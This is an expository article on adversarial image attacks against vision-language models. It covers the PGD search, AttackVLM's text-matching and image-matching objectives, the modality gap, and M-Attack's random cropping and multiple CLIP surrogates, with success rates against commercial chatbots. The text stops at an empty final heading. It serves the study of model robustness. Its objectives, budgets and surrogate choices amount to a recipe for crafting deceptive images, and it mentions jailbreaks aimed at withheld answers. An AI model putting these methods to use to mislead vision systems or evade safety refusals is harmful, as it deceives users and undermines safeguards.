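# Adversarial attacks on vision-language models that use external guidance

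## What is an adversarial image, and what does "external guidance" mean?

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is an AI system, such as a chatbot that accepts photographs, that takes an image and a text, usually a question about the image, and answers in text. An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model give the answer the attacker wants, or at least a wrong one. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered a photograph of a military tank so that Granite-Vision, a small open model, described it as an ambulance. Attackers also use adversarial images to try to make a model give instructions it would otherwise withhold.

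Computer vision researchers knew of adversarial images before LVLMs existed. The early attacks targeted classifiers, programs that pick one label from a fixed list, so a wrong answer was easy to define. An LVLM answers in free text, so the attacker needs a way to measure whether an unfinished image is getting closer to producing the desired answer. That measure often comes from outside the attacked model, such as a sentence to match, a picture to imitate, or a second model that scores each attempt. Here, "external guidance" means all such help, though it is not an established category in the research.

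### From image to answer

Most current LVLMs have three parts. In a recent example, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion, through a connecting module of only 50 million. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, an embedding. The connecting module converts each embedding into the format in which the language model represents words. The language model then receives the converted patches, followed by the question, and processes the whole row as if it were text. In symbols, for an image x and a question q:

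V = E(x),  Z = P(V),  answer = f([Z ; emb(q)])

Here E is the encoder, P is the connecting module, f is the language model and emb(q) is the embedded question. The connecting module can be a single linear layer, a small neural network or a more complex component such as the Q-Former (*Vision Inference Former*, 2026). LLaVA, an open model from 2023, made the simple version standard, and *From Pixels to Words* (2026) lists the widely used InternVL and Qwen-VL series among the models that followed it.

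Developers rarely build the encoder from scratch. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the components of thirteen open models that attackers commonly use. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo share one type of encoder, and BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share another. An image that fools a shared encoder may therefore work against several products.

An attacker has good reason to care how much of the image recognition happens in the encoder. Lee and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a dog on grass. A simple linear test on the connecting module's output already separated the dog from the background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03. If the concept is present before the language model starts, an attacker who changes it there has already made much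 of the change the attack needs. Lee and colleagues trained only the connecting module and left the language model frozen, so the result may hold less well for models whose parts were all trained together.

Some newer models have no separate encoder. They feed raw image patches almost directly into the language model, which must learn to process images itself. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that, at the scales they measured, such models need more training to match the quality of models with encoders. Extrapolating from these results, they expect the gap to close at around 10²² computing operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. An attack that relies on a separate encoder has no obvious target in such a model, though an attacker with full access could still compute how each pixel affects the answer.

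Many of the encoders in use come from CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network embeds images and the other embeds texts, both as lists of numbers of the same length. For each batch of N images and N captions, training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point the same way, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. Each batch held 32,768 true pairs, which gave more than a billion false ones. With the trained networks, anyone can compute how well a picture fits a sentence and which pixel changes would make it fit better. Several of the attacks on LVLMs consist almost entirely of cross-modal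 alignment, which means pushing an image's embedding towards that of a text.

### Searching for the image

Formally, an adversarial image is the solution of an optimisation problem with a limit on it. Write F for the model, x for the clean image, δ for the change and L for a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from some reference text. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give three versions of the problem. For the image alone they reduce to these:

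- any wrong answer: choose δ to maximise L(F(x + δ), true answer)
- a chosen answer: choose δ to minimise L(F(x + δ), target answer)
- a forbidden answer: choose δ to maximise the probability that F(x + δ) contains harmful content

All three carry the same condition, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Attackers most often use it to limit the largest change in any single pixel value, so they can alter every pixel, but only slightly. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, set ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel of brightness 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. They also tried budgets from 2 to 64 on one model, UniDiffuser. As the budget grew, the picture kept getting worse, but the effect on the answer levelled off.

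Zini and colleagues state their budgets on a scale from 0 to 1, while Zhao and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 255. Zini and colleagues' smallest budget, 0.05, equals 12.75 on the second scale. Their largest, 0.20, equals 51, a fifth of the full range from black to white.

The standard method of search is projected gradient descent (PGD), for which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, provided the usual reference. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every pixel by a fixed step in the helpful direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

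next image = Π( current image + α · sign(gradient) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, or pulling back. To minimise a loss, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

In a simple example, an attacker wants to raise the similarity score of an image with two pixels, valued 100 and 200, using a budget of 8 and a step of 3. At the start, the score rises by 0.20 for each unit of brightness added to the first pixel and falls by 0.05 for each unit added to the second. The attack uses only the signs of these slopes, so it raises the first pixel by 3 and lowers the second by 3, giving (103, 197), and then (106, 194) after another step. The third step would reach (109, 191), which is outside the budget for both pixels, so the projection returns them to (108, 192). If the second slope has now changed sign, brightening the second pixel helps, and the next step leads to (111, 195),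 which the projection corrects to (108, 195). The fast gradient sign method, an older one-step method, would have gone straight to (108, 192) and stopped there, leaving the second pixel too dark.

A real input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 such values, and Zhao and colleagues ran 100 steps. The search is not guaranteed to find the best possible change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that much better solutions are at least hard to find this way. But their networks classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the result may not hold for an LVLM, which is far larger and less regular.

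### What an attacker knows and wants

PGD needs a gradient, and computing one requires access to a model's internals. An attacker with access to the entire LVLM, called white-box access, can trace each pixel's effect through all three parts to the words of the answer.

An attacker who knows only the vision encoder has to influence the model's output indirectly. Zini and colleagues altered a source photograph until the encoder gave it nearly the same embedding as an unrelated target photograph. The attack takes little compute because the search doesn't use the language model, and the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models they attacked.

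The attacker with the least access sees only the model's answers, as any customer of a commercial service does. This attacker can estimate the gradient by querying the model. Zhao and colleagues added small random changes to an image, sent each variant to the model and measured how similar each answer was to the target sentence. They then averaged the random changes, weighting each by how much it raised or lowered that similarity, to get an approximate gradient. Each estimate took 100 queries. The attacker can instead make the image on a surrogate, a model that they can fully inspect, and hope that it also deceives the victim model. Success on a model that was not used to make the image is called transfer.

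Papers disagree on what to call the cases between full access and none. Liu and colleagues classify both encoder gradients and surrogates as "gray-box" access, while *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts surrogates under "black-box". In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025), a gray-box attacker typically knows the architecture but lacks the full weights or gradients. Zini and colleagues call their attack white-box, although it uses only the encoder. Jain and colleagues list the work of Zhao and colleagues as both gray-box and black-box, and their count of 65 studies (36 black-box, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 mixed) would differ under another survey's definitions. It is safer to state which component the attacker had access to.

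A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular answer, which is much harder than producing any wrong answer, the goal of an untargeted attack. With their smallest budget, Zini and colleagues achieved untargeted success rates between 93% and 99.8% on the four models, but targeted rates ranged from 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% on Granite-Vision. The targeted task was hard partly because they paired source and target photographs at random, so a model might have to be made to see a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Even so, the gap fits the geometry of the problem, since almost any direction leads away from the original embedding and few lead to a given other one.

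A jailbreak is an attempt to get an answer that the model should refuse to give. Dai and colleagues point out that such an answer makes sense as a reply to the request, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack produces a reply that is wrong about the image. A jailbreak need not involve hidden changes to pixels, since some attackers print the forbidden request inside the image as text.

### Targets, surrogates and generators

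These attacks can use three kinds of outside component. The *target* is the sentence, picture or sample of harmful material that the adversarial image should come to resemble. The *surrogate* stands in for the victim model when the attacker measures progress. An *auxiliary generator* produces something the attacker lacks, most often a picture that fits the target sentence. An attack can fail because the target is badly chosen, the surrogate differs too much from the victim, or the generator produces the wrong thing.

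Zhao and colleagues used all three in one attack. They picked a random caption from a public collection, generated an image from it with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, and altered a photograph until its embedding in a surrogate model such as CLIP was close to that of the generated image. They needed access to the surrogate's internals to compute the gradient, but not to the generator's, so a closed commercial service such as Midjourney would also have worked in place of Stable Diffusion.

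| Attack | Target | What measures progress | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zini and colleagues, untargeted | none | the victim's own encoder | none |
| Zini and colleagues, targeted | a photograph | the victim's own encoder | none |
| Zhao and colleagues, matching a text | a sentence | surrogate image and text encoders | none |
| Zhao and colleagues, matching an image | a sentence, drawn as a picture | a surrogate image encoder | Stable Diffusion |
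| Zhao and colleagues, by queries | a sentence | a text encoder applied to the victim's answers | none |

The untargeted attack in the first row needs no external guidance, because it only pushes the embedding away from its starting point. Later researchers' criticism that earlier attacks depend on predefined targets therefore doesn't apply to it. In the last row, the attacker queries the victim model directly but still needs a target sentence and an external encoder to compare the model's answers with that sentence.

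Published surveys group attacks by other criteria. Jain and colleagues group them by the attacker's goal and treat access as a separate dimension. Dai and colleagues combine the goal with the way the attacker manipulates the input, Liu and colleagues divide the field by type of attack, and Ye and colleagues first separate attacks during training from attacks during use. Attacks that use the same outside component can fall into different categories in all of these surveys. For example, moving an image's embedding toward that of a harmless caption takes nearly the same calculation as moving it toward that of a weapon, yet the first counts as an attack on accuracy and the second as a jailbreak. This distinction is unstable even within one survey. Jain and colleagues discuss a 2023 attack by Shayegani and others among attacks on accuracy, but list it in a table among attacks on safety.

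### CLIP score and success rate

Many of the results are CLIP scores. A CLIP score is the cosine similarity of two CLIP embeddings, either of an image and a text or of two texts, and the two uses have different scales. With one version of CLIP, Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 0.142 between ordinary photographs and unrelated sentences, and 0.313 between the same sentences and pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from them. An image-text score of about 0.3 is therefore a good match. Two texts score much higher even when they are unrelated. With the same version of CLIP, the six victim models' descriptions of unaltered photographs scored between 0.437 and 0.515 against unrelated target sentences. A score of 0.5 between an answer and a target may therefore mean that the attack did nothing. The attack's effect is the rise above the clean image's score. Scores also depend on the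 version of CLIP. One model, BLIP, gave answers to clean images that scored 0.499 with one CLIP text encoder and 0.344 with another.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Zini and colleagues asked each victim model for a one-sentence description and used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to decide whether two descriptions had the same content. A targeted attempt succeeded if the new description matched the target image, and an untargeted one succeeded if it no longer matched the description of the original. Other researchers use different judges and thresholds, so attacks with the same ASR in two papers can differ considerably in strength.

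## How is an image forced to match a target text, and why did a target image work better?

Many targeted attacks on LVLMs build on AttackVLM, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker cannot see inside the victim model or change the user's question, but wants the answer to match a particular sentence. Pushing the image's embedding towards the sentence's embedding worked extremely well on the surrogate model, but pushing it towards the embedding of a picture generated from the sentence worked better on the victim models.

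### Three objectives

Write Eₛ and Tₛ for the surrogate's image and text encoders, x for the clean image, δ for the change and t for the target sentence. The direct plan, text matching, is

choose δ to maximise cos( Eₛ(x + δ), Tₛ(t) )

with every pixel change inside the budget ε.

Zhao and colleagues had a reason to distrust this objective before they ran anything. Earlier research had suggested that models of this kind may treat a sentence as a bag of words, responding to the words it contains and much less to their arrangement. To such a model "an astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" are nearly the same target. Their alternative, image matching, replaces the sentence with a picture from a text-to-image generator G:

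choose δ to maximise cos( Eₛ(x + δ), Eₛ(G(t)) )

The text encoder drops out, and the surrogate only has to compare images with images.

The third objective works on the victim's answer. With F for the victim model, the attacker tries to

choose δ to maximise cos( Tₛ(F(x + δ)), Tₛ(t) )

This comes closest to what the attacker wants, but F is closed, so the gradient has to come from queries. Let s be the similarity between an answer and the target sentence, and let r₁ to r_N be random patterns of noise. Then

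gradient ≈ (1 / Nσ) · Σ [ s(x + δ + σrₙ) − s(x + δ) ] · rₙ

Suppose the current answer scores 0.50. A noise pattern that raises the score to 0.53 is added to the sum with weight +0.03. One that lowers it to 0.48 gets weight −0.02, which reverses the pattern, and one that leaves the answer unchanged adds nothing. Zhao and colleagues needed about 800 queries per image over eight steps. They set σ, the strength of the noise, to 8 brightness units, so many pixels in the query images exceeded the budget, which applied only to the final image.

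They ran the image-matching attack first, then used queries to refine its result. In a separate test on UniDiffuser, they tried different splits of the budget of 8 between the two stages, and a suitable split did better than either stage alone.

### The reversal

Zhao and colleagues took clean images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and target sentences from the captions of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They paired them at random, so the attack might have to make a model describe a photograph of a fish as a teenager on a skateboard. They ran 100 PGD steps of one brightness unit each, within the budget of 8, which took about 0.6 seconds per image on one graphics processor. They then asked most of the victim models, "what is the content of this image?"

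Text matching scored much higher than image matching on the surrogate models. With CLIP ViT-B/32, text matching raised the average similarity between the image and the target sentence from 0.142 to 0.570, while image matching raised it to only 0.302. Text matching also scored higher on the other four surrogates tested, such as BLIP, where the scores were 0.679 and 0.277.

The order reversed on the victim models. The table shows the similarity between the victim's answer and the target sentence, averaged over five CLIP text encoders. Img2Prompt, in the last row, turns an image into a text prompt for a language model.

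| Victim | Clean image | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |

On MiniGPT-4, text matching scored 0.026 higher than the clean image and image matching scored 0.105 higher, about four times the gain. Image matching also did better on UniDiffuser, but by a smaller margin. The two methods differed very little on LLaVA and Img2Prompt, because neither changed those models' answers much, and text matching scored slightly higher on LLaVA under two of the five text encoders. Zhao and colleagues also attacked BLIP and BLIP-2, where image matching reached 0.755 and 0.543. But the text-matching scores they report for these two models are identical to three decimal places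 under all five encoders, probably because of a copying error, so the comparison is unusable for both models.

Queries raised every score, most of all on Img2Prompt, where image matching alone had achieved almost nothing. But the query stage maximises the similarity of two CLIP-style text embeddings, and the evaluation measures the same kind of similarity, so part of the rise may come from wording that scores higher with CLIP without being closer in meaning to the target text.

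The published examples show that the answers can change completely. MiniGPT-4 described a picture of a monkey with a lightsaber as an astronaut riding a horse through the night sky, close to the target sentence. Asked how the picture might make people feel, it kept talking about the astronaut. Some attacks partly failed, and LLaVA's answer mixed the original scene with the target. More PGD steps within the same budget could often fix these failures. Adding random noise to the image weakened the attack. In one example, a painting of three sunflowers had been altered so that it was described as "a red and black bird sitting on top of a tree branch". With a little noise, the description changed to a bird on a sunflower, and with more noise it returned to a painting of three sunflowers.

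### Later tests of the reversal

A similarity score doesn't show whether an answer states the target, so success rates are a useful second check. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reran both of AttackVLM's matching objectives on 1,000 pairs of photographs and captions, with the same budget and number of steps, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. They also attacked InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT, a 72-billion-parameter successor to LLaVA.

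| Victim | Targeted success, text matching | Targeted success, image matching |
|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 48.2% | 72.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6% | 82.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 73.7% | 84.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.0% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA | 27.6% | 61.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 4.1% | 15.6% |

Image matching worked better than text matching on all six models. On UniDiffuser, text matching still spoiled the description of the original picture in 91.1% of cases, but it produced the target description in only 48.2%.

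*Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results. On ViECap, a captioning program built on the small language model GPT-2, text matching had the higher CLIP score, 0.770 against 0.754, but image matching had the higher success rate as judged by GPT-4, 76.6% against 69.3%. This success rate is higher than a strict count would be because it gives half a point for an answer that is merely wrong. On SmallCap, another captioner, image matching did clearly better on both measures. Both methods failed on two sizes of LLaVA, with success rates between 2.6% and 3.6%, and on the smaller one text matching was ahead by less than half a percentage point. The paper's CLIP scores for UniDiffuser agree with AttackVLM's to the third digit, so they add no independent evidence.

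The two sets of results for LLaVA are hard to reconcile unless the surrogate models differed. Wang and colleagues give settings for surrogates as large as the encoders inside the models they attacked, which may have made their attacks easier. Still, wherever either method clearly worked, matching a target image had the higher success rate.

### Closer to the sentence than a picture of it

Text matching raised similarity scores on the surrogate too far. The text-matched photographs still looked like unrelated scenes, yet their average score with the target sentences was 0.570, far above the 0.313 for Stable Diffusion's pictures of those sentences. As angles between embeddings, an unrelated photograph lies about 82 degrees from the sentence, a picture of the sentence about 72 degrees, and a text-matched photograph about 55 degrees. An image-matched photograph lies at 72 degrees, almost exactly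 the same as a picture of the sentence.

These are averages, so some natural pictures must score above 0.313, and the pictures were generated. But *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reached the same conclusion with encoders that also handle sound. Related inputs of different kinds, such as a photograph of a dog and a recording of barking, had fairly low similarity, and an adversarial change could bring two unrelated inputs much closer together than any natural pair.

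Zhao and colleagues explained the reversal only briefly, saying that it "suggests overfitting". An overfitted image exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other models don't share. PGD only maximizes the similarity score. Once an image scores as more similar to the sentence than real pictures do, any further gain must come from something other than looking like the scene, and there is no reason to expect that gain to transfer to other models. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

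Wang and colleagues later added a second text objective, which compares the image with the sentence at several intermediate layers of the surrogate as well as at the last one. Without using a target image, this raised targeted success from 48.2% to 78.2% on UniDiffuser and from 27.6% to 62.6% on LLaVA, slightly above plain image matching in both cases. Such large gains suggest that the weakness of text matching lies in relying on one final score, which PGD can raise in ways that don't help the attack, rather than in using a sentence as the target.

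Overfitting to the wrong encoder can't be the whole explanation. According to *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024), UniDiffuser uses CLIP ViT-B/32 as its vision encoder, so an attacker with that surrogate has the victim's own encoder. This may be why text matching did so much better on UniDiffuser than on AttackVLM's other victims. Yet Wang and colleagues, who appear to have used this encoder against UniDiffuser, still found image matching ahead of text matching by 24 percentage points. If the encoder was the same, the image had the intended embedding inside the victim too, but the rest of the model often failed to turn that embedding into the target sentence.

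### The modality gap

A possible reason is how CLIP arranges its embeddings. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP places images in one region of the embedding space and texts in another, so even a photograph of a dog and the words "a photograph of a dog" are some distance apart. They named the distance between the two regions the modality gap. For 5,000 pictures with their captions, the centres of the regions were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1.

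CLIP can work this way because its training only requires the right caption to be closer to an image than the wrong captions are, so the right caption may still be far away. Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the networks' random starting values. An untrained network's outputs already lie in a narrow cone, and networks with different starting values produce different cones. Training then keeps the cones apart. When they trained a model that started with almost no gap (0.04), the gap grew to 0.75, while in a model with the usual start it grew from 1.19 to 1.30.

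Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a gap even in a simulation without the causes proposed in earlier work, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and captions that omit much of what the image shows. The gap's existence is not disputed, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as a common and pronounced feature of CLIP-style models.

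An invented example with three numbers per embedding shows how the gap could mislead an attack. The first number is negative for images and positive for texts, the second measures "dog" and the third measures "boat". The sentence "a boat" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), a photograph of a boat is (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and a photograph of a dog is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Each embedding has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their entries. The boat photograph therefore scores −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28 with the sentence. Suppose the attacker alters the dog photograph until its embedding is (0, 0.8, 0.6). It now scores 0.48 with the sentence, higher than the boat photograph, although its "dog" number is still larger than its "boat" number. Much of the gain came from changing the first number, which doesn't measure boats. If the target is the boat photograph instead, the first number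 already matches, so the attacker has to replace "dog" with "boat".

### Does the gap explain the reversal?

Liang and colleagues did not study attacks, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure where their images lay in relation to the gap. The most direct test came later, from Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*. They kept a sentence as the target but added a term that holds the image on the image side. With z for the embedding of the altered image, t now for that of the target sentence, and g for the direction from the centre of the images to the centre of the texts, their objective is

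choose δ to maximise cos(z, t) + λ · (t − z)·g

The target is fixed, so the second term can grow only if z moves back along g, away from the texts. With the weight λ set to 0.5 for CLIP, the altered images were, on average, at the same position along g as clean ones. With λ = 0, the attack only matches the image to the target text.

The experiment used 350 photographs and targets of the form "A photo of a {class}", where {class} was one of 1,000 class names. Two captioning programs, one trained on MS-COCO and the other on Conceptual Captions, turned the resulting embeddings into text. An attempt succeeded if the target was among the ten class names closest to the caption, which happened for 2.0% and 1.7% of clean images. The table gives each version's best success rate.

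| Addition to text matching | MS-COCO captioner | Conceptual Captions captioner |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| a push towards the image side | 57.4% | 64.9% |
| a push in a random direction | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| a push towards the text side | 36.0% | 38.6% |

The random-direction control shows that an arbitrary extra term does not help. Sawai and Zhou also confirmed that plain text matching drifts towards the texts as its score rises, and that a higher score does not always bring more success. On a second encoder, ImageBind, plain text matching produced the target caption in 48% of cases when stopped at a similarity of 0.6, and in 45% at 0.7. With the extra term, success rose from 51% to 56% between the same two stopping points. Too strong a push lowered the peak again, because it left the image less freedom to approach the target.

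None of this made a difference to a classifier. When the task was to pick the class name most similar to the image, plain text matching succeeded every time, because a classifier only ranks similarities, and the target name can rank first even if the image's embedding is unnatural. A captioner has to pass the embedding through a network trained on ordinary ones. An LVLM's connecting module and language model were also trained on ordinary embeddings, so it's reasonable to expect a similar effect there. The experiment doesn't prove it, because Sawai and Zhou attacked an encoder they had full access to, with a budget of 32 (four times AttackVLM's), and their captioners read a single embedding per image, whereas most LVLMs read one for each patch.

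Captioners' training on images can't fully explain why they fail on text-side embeddings. If it did, a captioner trained on texts should do better with text-side embeddings, but the one Sawai and Zhou built also did better with images held on the image side, by 72.0% to 57.4%. The position of the embedding evidently matters for some other reason too. Images near the text side may carry less of the target's content, as in the example of the boat, though nobody has shown this.

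A simpler explanation, which does not depend on the gap, is that a target image contains more detail than a sentence. A picture of a boat specifies a colour, a shape, a background and a viewpoint, all of which the words "a boat" leave open. Wang and colleagues describe image matching as more visually grounded guidance, and the later attacks on commercial models also rely mostly on pictures. But the extra detail was not decisive in Sawai and Zhou's tests. Their attack used only a class name in a stock phrase as its target, yet in all four captioning comparisons it beat CrossFire, an earlier attack that turns the target sentence into a picture and matches that.

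## How did image matching come to fool commercial models?

AttackVLM's image matching had some success on the open models of 2023, but it barely worked on commercial chatbots. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested AttackVLM on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a budget of 16, twice the original, and it succeeded in at most 2% of attempts. Their own attack, M-Attack, succeeded in 95% of attempts on GPT-4o. Like AttackVLM, M-Attack pushes the embedding of an altered photograph towards that of a target picture, but it works on a random crop of the photograph at each step and uses three surrogates at once.

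### Why the earlier images failed

Li and colleagues first examined failed attempts by three attacks: AttackVLM, AnyAttack (a noise generator, described below) and SSA-CWA, which uses several surrogates and had achieved 22% success on Google's Bard chatbot. In the failed images, the pixel changes were distributed almost uniformly, and no object or shape stood out. The victim models' answers were also often vague, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The table shows the share of failed attempts that got a vague answer.

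| Victim | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 13% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 13% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 76% | 75% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the commercial models either ignored the disturbance or detected it without being able to interpret it. But vague answers were common only on Gemini. On GPT-4o and Claude, at least 71% of the failures produced a clear answer. A uniform pattern in failed images also doesn't prove that uniformity caused the failure. Li and colleagues got better evidence by changing the search.

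### Cropping at every step

Write y for the target picture, E₁ to Eₘ for the image encoders of m surrogates, and C and C′ for random crops, drawn afresh at every step. M-Attack's objective is

choose δ to maximise (1/m) · Σ cos( Eⱼ(C(x + δ)), Eⱼ(C′(y)) )

within the budget. At each step, the attack cuts out a random rectangle that covers between half and all of the current image, enlarges it to the full 224 by 224 pixels and measures its average similarity to the target. It then takes one gradient step on the pixels inside the rectangle, as in PGD. The next step uses a different rectangle, and the search runs for 300 steps.

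Because the encoder rarely receives the same view twice, a pattern that raises the score only at one exact position gains little from this procedure, while one that resembles part of the target can keep gaining from crop to crop. Each crop covers more than half of the image, so any two must overlap, and successive steps revise some of the same pixels and add some new ones. If the crops are square, the smallest has sides 71% as long as the image's, and every crop contains the middle 41% of the width and height. The attack therefore revises the centre at every step and the corners only some of the time. Li and colleagues' heat maps show the changes gathering in the centre, where the main subject of a photograph often is.

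The size of the crops matters. When they covered only 10% to 40% of the image, success fell to 57% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude 3.5. Cropping the target made little difference, but most attempts failed when the photograph wasn't cropped. Li and colleagues also tried rotating or shifting the photograph, which cuts part of it off, and this worked fairly well. Changing its colours worked much less well. So the improvement depends on changing which part of the image the encoder receives, not just on adding variety.

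### Results on models from 2024 and 2025

The main test used 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with a budget of 16. The victims were all models from 2024 and 2025. Each victim described both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted a score above 0.3 as a success. As a stricter check, they labelled each target picture by hand with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many appeared in the victim's description of the altered photograph.

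| Victim | Success | More than half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |

The instructions to the judge describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as related but not highly similar, so a "success" may share only a general theme with the target. On GPT-4o, the gap between 95% and 54% suggests how many answers were of this kind. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 images, success on GPT-4o fell to 86.8%, or 61.4% with a threshold of 0.5 and 23.4% with 0.8. They didn't report a larger test on GPT-4.5 or o1, so the claim of over 90% is based on 100 images per model.

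The budget also mattered more for some models than for others. Halving it to 8 reduced the success rate to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5. With a budget of 4, the attack succeeded in 26% of attempts on GPT-4o and almost never on Claude.

Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. The attack fooled Claude 3.7 with extended thinking 35% of the time, about as often as without it, and Gemini's thinking version 81% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, after similar vision components have already misread the image. In later tests, OpenAI's o3 sometimes mentioned suspicious artefacts in an altered picture but still described the target in its final answer.

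### The closest match transferred worst

Li and colleagues made a comparison that helps explain why earlier attacks failed. They tested versions of the attack with and without cropping, and used the surrogates to measure how similar each finished image was to the target. The version without cropping produced the highest similarity but succeeded least often against the commercial models.

Text matching had followed the same pattern in AttackVLM, scoring higher than image matching on the surrogates but lower on the victims. The modality gap between images and texts may explain AttackVLM's result, but it can't explain M-Attack's, because every version of M-Attack matches images with images. Overfitting remains the most likely explanation. When every step uses the whole image, the search can exploit any peculiarity of the surrogates that raises the score. Random crops make many of these peculiarities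 useless.

M-Attack also maximises similarity, but between changing parts of the images, so lower similarity is not better in itself. Overall similarity is still a poor guide to success. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far M-Attack moved images from their originals in the embedding space of a CLIP encoder that was not among the surrogates. This distance had almost no correlation (0.04) with how well each image worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

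Li and colleagues also sketch a mathematical argument for cropping. If an attacker splits two images into patches and pairs each patch with its best match, the total mismatch can be smaller than the mismatch between the two whole-image embeddings. This is plausible when the images share objects in different places. But the argument concerns how well two images match on a given encoder, and their experiment shows that a better match on the surrogates does not necessarily transfer.

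### Several surrogates at once

M-Attack's surrogates are three versions of CLIP that differ in size, training data and patch size. ViT-B/32 uses patches 32 pixels wide, so it divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches. ViT-B/16 divides the same image into 196 patches, and ViT-g/14 into 256. Li and colleagues found that the encoders with small patches produced perturbations with fine detail, while the one with large patches preserved overall shapes better. Averaging the three similarity scores favours changes that work on all three models. Using a single surrogate lowered success and keyword matches by about 40%.

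| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| without ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

The attack depended heavily on ViT-B/32, the coarsest encoder, only when the victim was Claude. (The 26% in the table is lower than the 29% in the main results because Li and colleagues used a slightly smaller step on Claude there.) Replacing one of the CLIP models with BLIP-2 strengthened the attack on GPT-4o and Gemini but weakened it on Claude, so no choice of surrogates was best for every victim.

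Tests of M-Attack-V2, a successor to M-Attack, showed more clearly how victim models differ. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it with pairs of CLIP encoders that had the same patch size. On Claude 3.7, the pair with 32-pixel patches succeeded in 70% of attempts, against 16% for the 16-pixel pair and 6% for the 14-pixel pair. On GPT-4o, the same pairs succeeded in 79%, 96% and 94% of attempts, respectively. Much of Claude's apparent resistance to M-Attack may therefore have come from a poor choice of surrogates. In the same paper, M-Attack itself reached 85% on the later Claude Sonnet 5.5.

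### A generator instead of a search

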